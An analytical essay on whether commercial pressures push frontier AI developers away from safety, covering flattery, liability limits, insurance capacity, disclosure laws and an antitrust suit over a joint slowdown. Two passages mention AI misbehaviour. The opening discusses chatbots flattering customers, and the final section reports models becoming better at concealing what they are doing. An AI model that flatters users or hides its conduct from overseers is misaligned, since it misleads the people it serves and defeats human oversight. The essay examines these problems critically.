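Flattery is different because people may like it, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o suggested. The problem remains when developers sell to businesses, since the person a chatbot flatters is often the business's customer. A supplement shop, for example, might pay more for a model that agrees with shoppers than for one that sends them to a doctor.

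Customers have even less reason to care about harm to third parties. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written phishing email has no contract with the developer, and the criminal who sent it may be a customer who is satisfied with the product. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7bn and $2.3bn.

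The figure can be compared with Meta's projection that 10.1% of its revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Anthropic's estimate shows that the company has a financial reason to enforce its rules slowly, but not that it tolerated any rule-breakers to protect its income. Some of them, such as those who resold access without permission, may have harmed nobody. Anthropic disclosed its figure to investors, whereas Meta's reached the public through leaked documents.

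### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Liability is supposed to make companies care about third parties, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth $1.5tn at its offering price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe that does $10tn of damage, and a $20bn safeguard would lower the probability from 1% to 0.5%.

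| | Society | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10tn | $1.5tn |
| Expected gain from the safeguard | $50bn | $7.5bn |
| Cost of the safeguard | $20bn | $20bn |
| Net result | $30bn better off | $12.5bn worse off |

Shareholders would want the safeguard only if it cut the probability by at least 1.3 percentage points, whereas a cut of 0.2 points would be enough for society. Shavell's remedy of multiplying damages works when victims seldom sue, but it would not close this gap, because a company that cannot pay $10tn cannot pay a multiple of it.

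The victims would collect much less than the shareholders lost, because a company's market value consists mostly of expected future profit, which the catastrophe would wipe out. Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected roughly $117bn from its share sales. Together these would cover 2.5% of the damage.

A catastrophe could kill AI developers' directors and staff too, which gives them a reason for caution that the table leaves out. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Meta's executives faced no comparable danger from a teenager's depression. The platforms are therefore a poor guide to how AI developers will treat the largest risks. But personal danger restrains a company less if its leaders think a careless rival will take the same risk anyway, as models of a race predict.

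### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a company safer if the insurer inspects it and charges more for risky conduct. But an insurer must first be willing to sell the coverage, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, has enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers have been wary of smaller AI losses too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down at the same time, but a single fault in an AI model could simultaneously harm thousands of businesses that use it.

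Some specialist insurers do sell policies against chatbot errors, and OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300m for new AI risks by late 2025, according to the same newspaper. In the $10tn example, that would pay for 0.003% of the damage. Insurance may therefore improve everyday reliability, which customers already demand, but do little about catastrophes.

The US Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, offers one model for insuring larger risks. It requires reactor owners to buy roughly $500m of private insurance for each site and to share any accident costs above that, up to about $16bn. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, though $16bn would still be tiny compared with the loss in the example.

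### Disclosure laws

Since liability and insurance leave most of a catastrophe uncovered, Shavell's analysis suggests that rules have to do more of the work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Besides publishing a safety framework and following it, large developers must:

- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
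- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers

The maximum fine of $1m is too small to be a deterrent, but the law could still make careless conduct more expensive. Staff who can safely report dangers could provide the kind of internal records that greatly strengthened the cases against Meta and Uber. Incident reports could also help victims, insurers and customers learn what went wrong.

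The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks as well as report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. Using the previous year's revenue lowers the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. Anthropic earned $4.6bn in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138m, or 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the maximum for 2027 will be about $1.5bn. The power to withdraw a model is probably the greater threat, because the developer would lose time and customers.

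Anthropic has made some of its most candid disclosures under a much older kind of law, which lets investors sue if a prospectus omits something important. Chakravorti argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about risks to the public. This second prospectus would be most useful if members of the public could also sue over omissions.

### An agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together and strengthen their safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California, saying they had made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

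The subscribers object to competitors agreeing privately to restrain themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But when customers can switch easily, a company needs an agreement with its competitors to slow down without losing too much business.

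US law gives the subscribers some support. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies may do better by arguing that they made no agreement, since publicly endorsing an essay does not commit anyone to a date or a limit.

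Even someone who wants slower development could reasonably share the subscribers' worry. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5bn on short-term computing in the third quarter. A joint slowdown could therefore save developers a lot of money. An agreement that specified safety tests and let outsiders check them would be easier to defend than one that only limited how fast products improve. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the talks or at least enable them. China's delivery apps had similar help when they ended late fines, because the official union federation negotiated with all of them.

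### What would count against each side

The two sides expect different outcomes in the next few years, and a result in either side's column of this table would be evidence against the other side's view.

| Test | If developers repeat the pattern | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ads become a large part of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI favours versions of ChatGPT that earn more from ads | It keeps ad results out of the choice and lets outsiders check |
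| Anthropic enforces its rules on customers | Rule-breakers still provide 5–7% of revenue, or Anthropic stops reporting the figure | Their share falls, even though enforcement costs revenue |
| A safeguard loses customers to a rival | The developer weakens it and cites competition | The developer keeps it, or the rival adopts it too |
| A model reaches a danger threshold | The developer reinterprets the threshold and releases the model | It holds the model back while rivals keep selling theirs |

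Without a test agreed in advance, sceptics can dismiss almost any precaution as marketing and a company's defenders can excuse almost any retreat as prudent. It would help to count only precautions that cost a company at least 1% of its annual revenue, about the share of ad revenue that hiding likes cost Instagram. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that is roughly $680m a year.

The last test in the table may come soon. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo says meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic also warned that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

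It may be hard to tell whether frontier AI developers have repeated the pattern. Anthropic expects that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline, partly because the models have become better at concealing what they are doing. Its models also do a growing share of its safety research. The company might therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous, which would not count as commercial incentives displacing safety. And since its policy does not promise a delay in a close race with a careless rival, a release during such a race would be weaker evidence of its priorities than one made with a clear lead.
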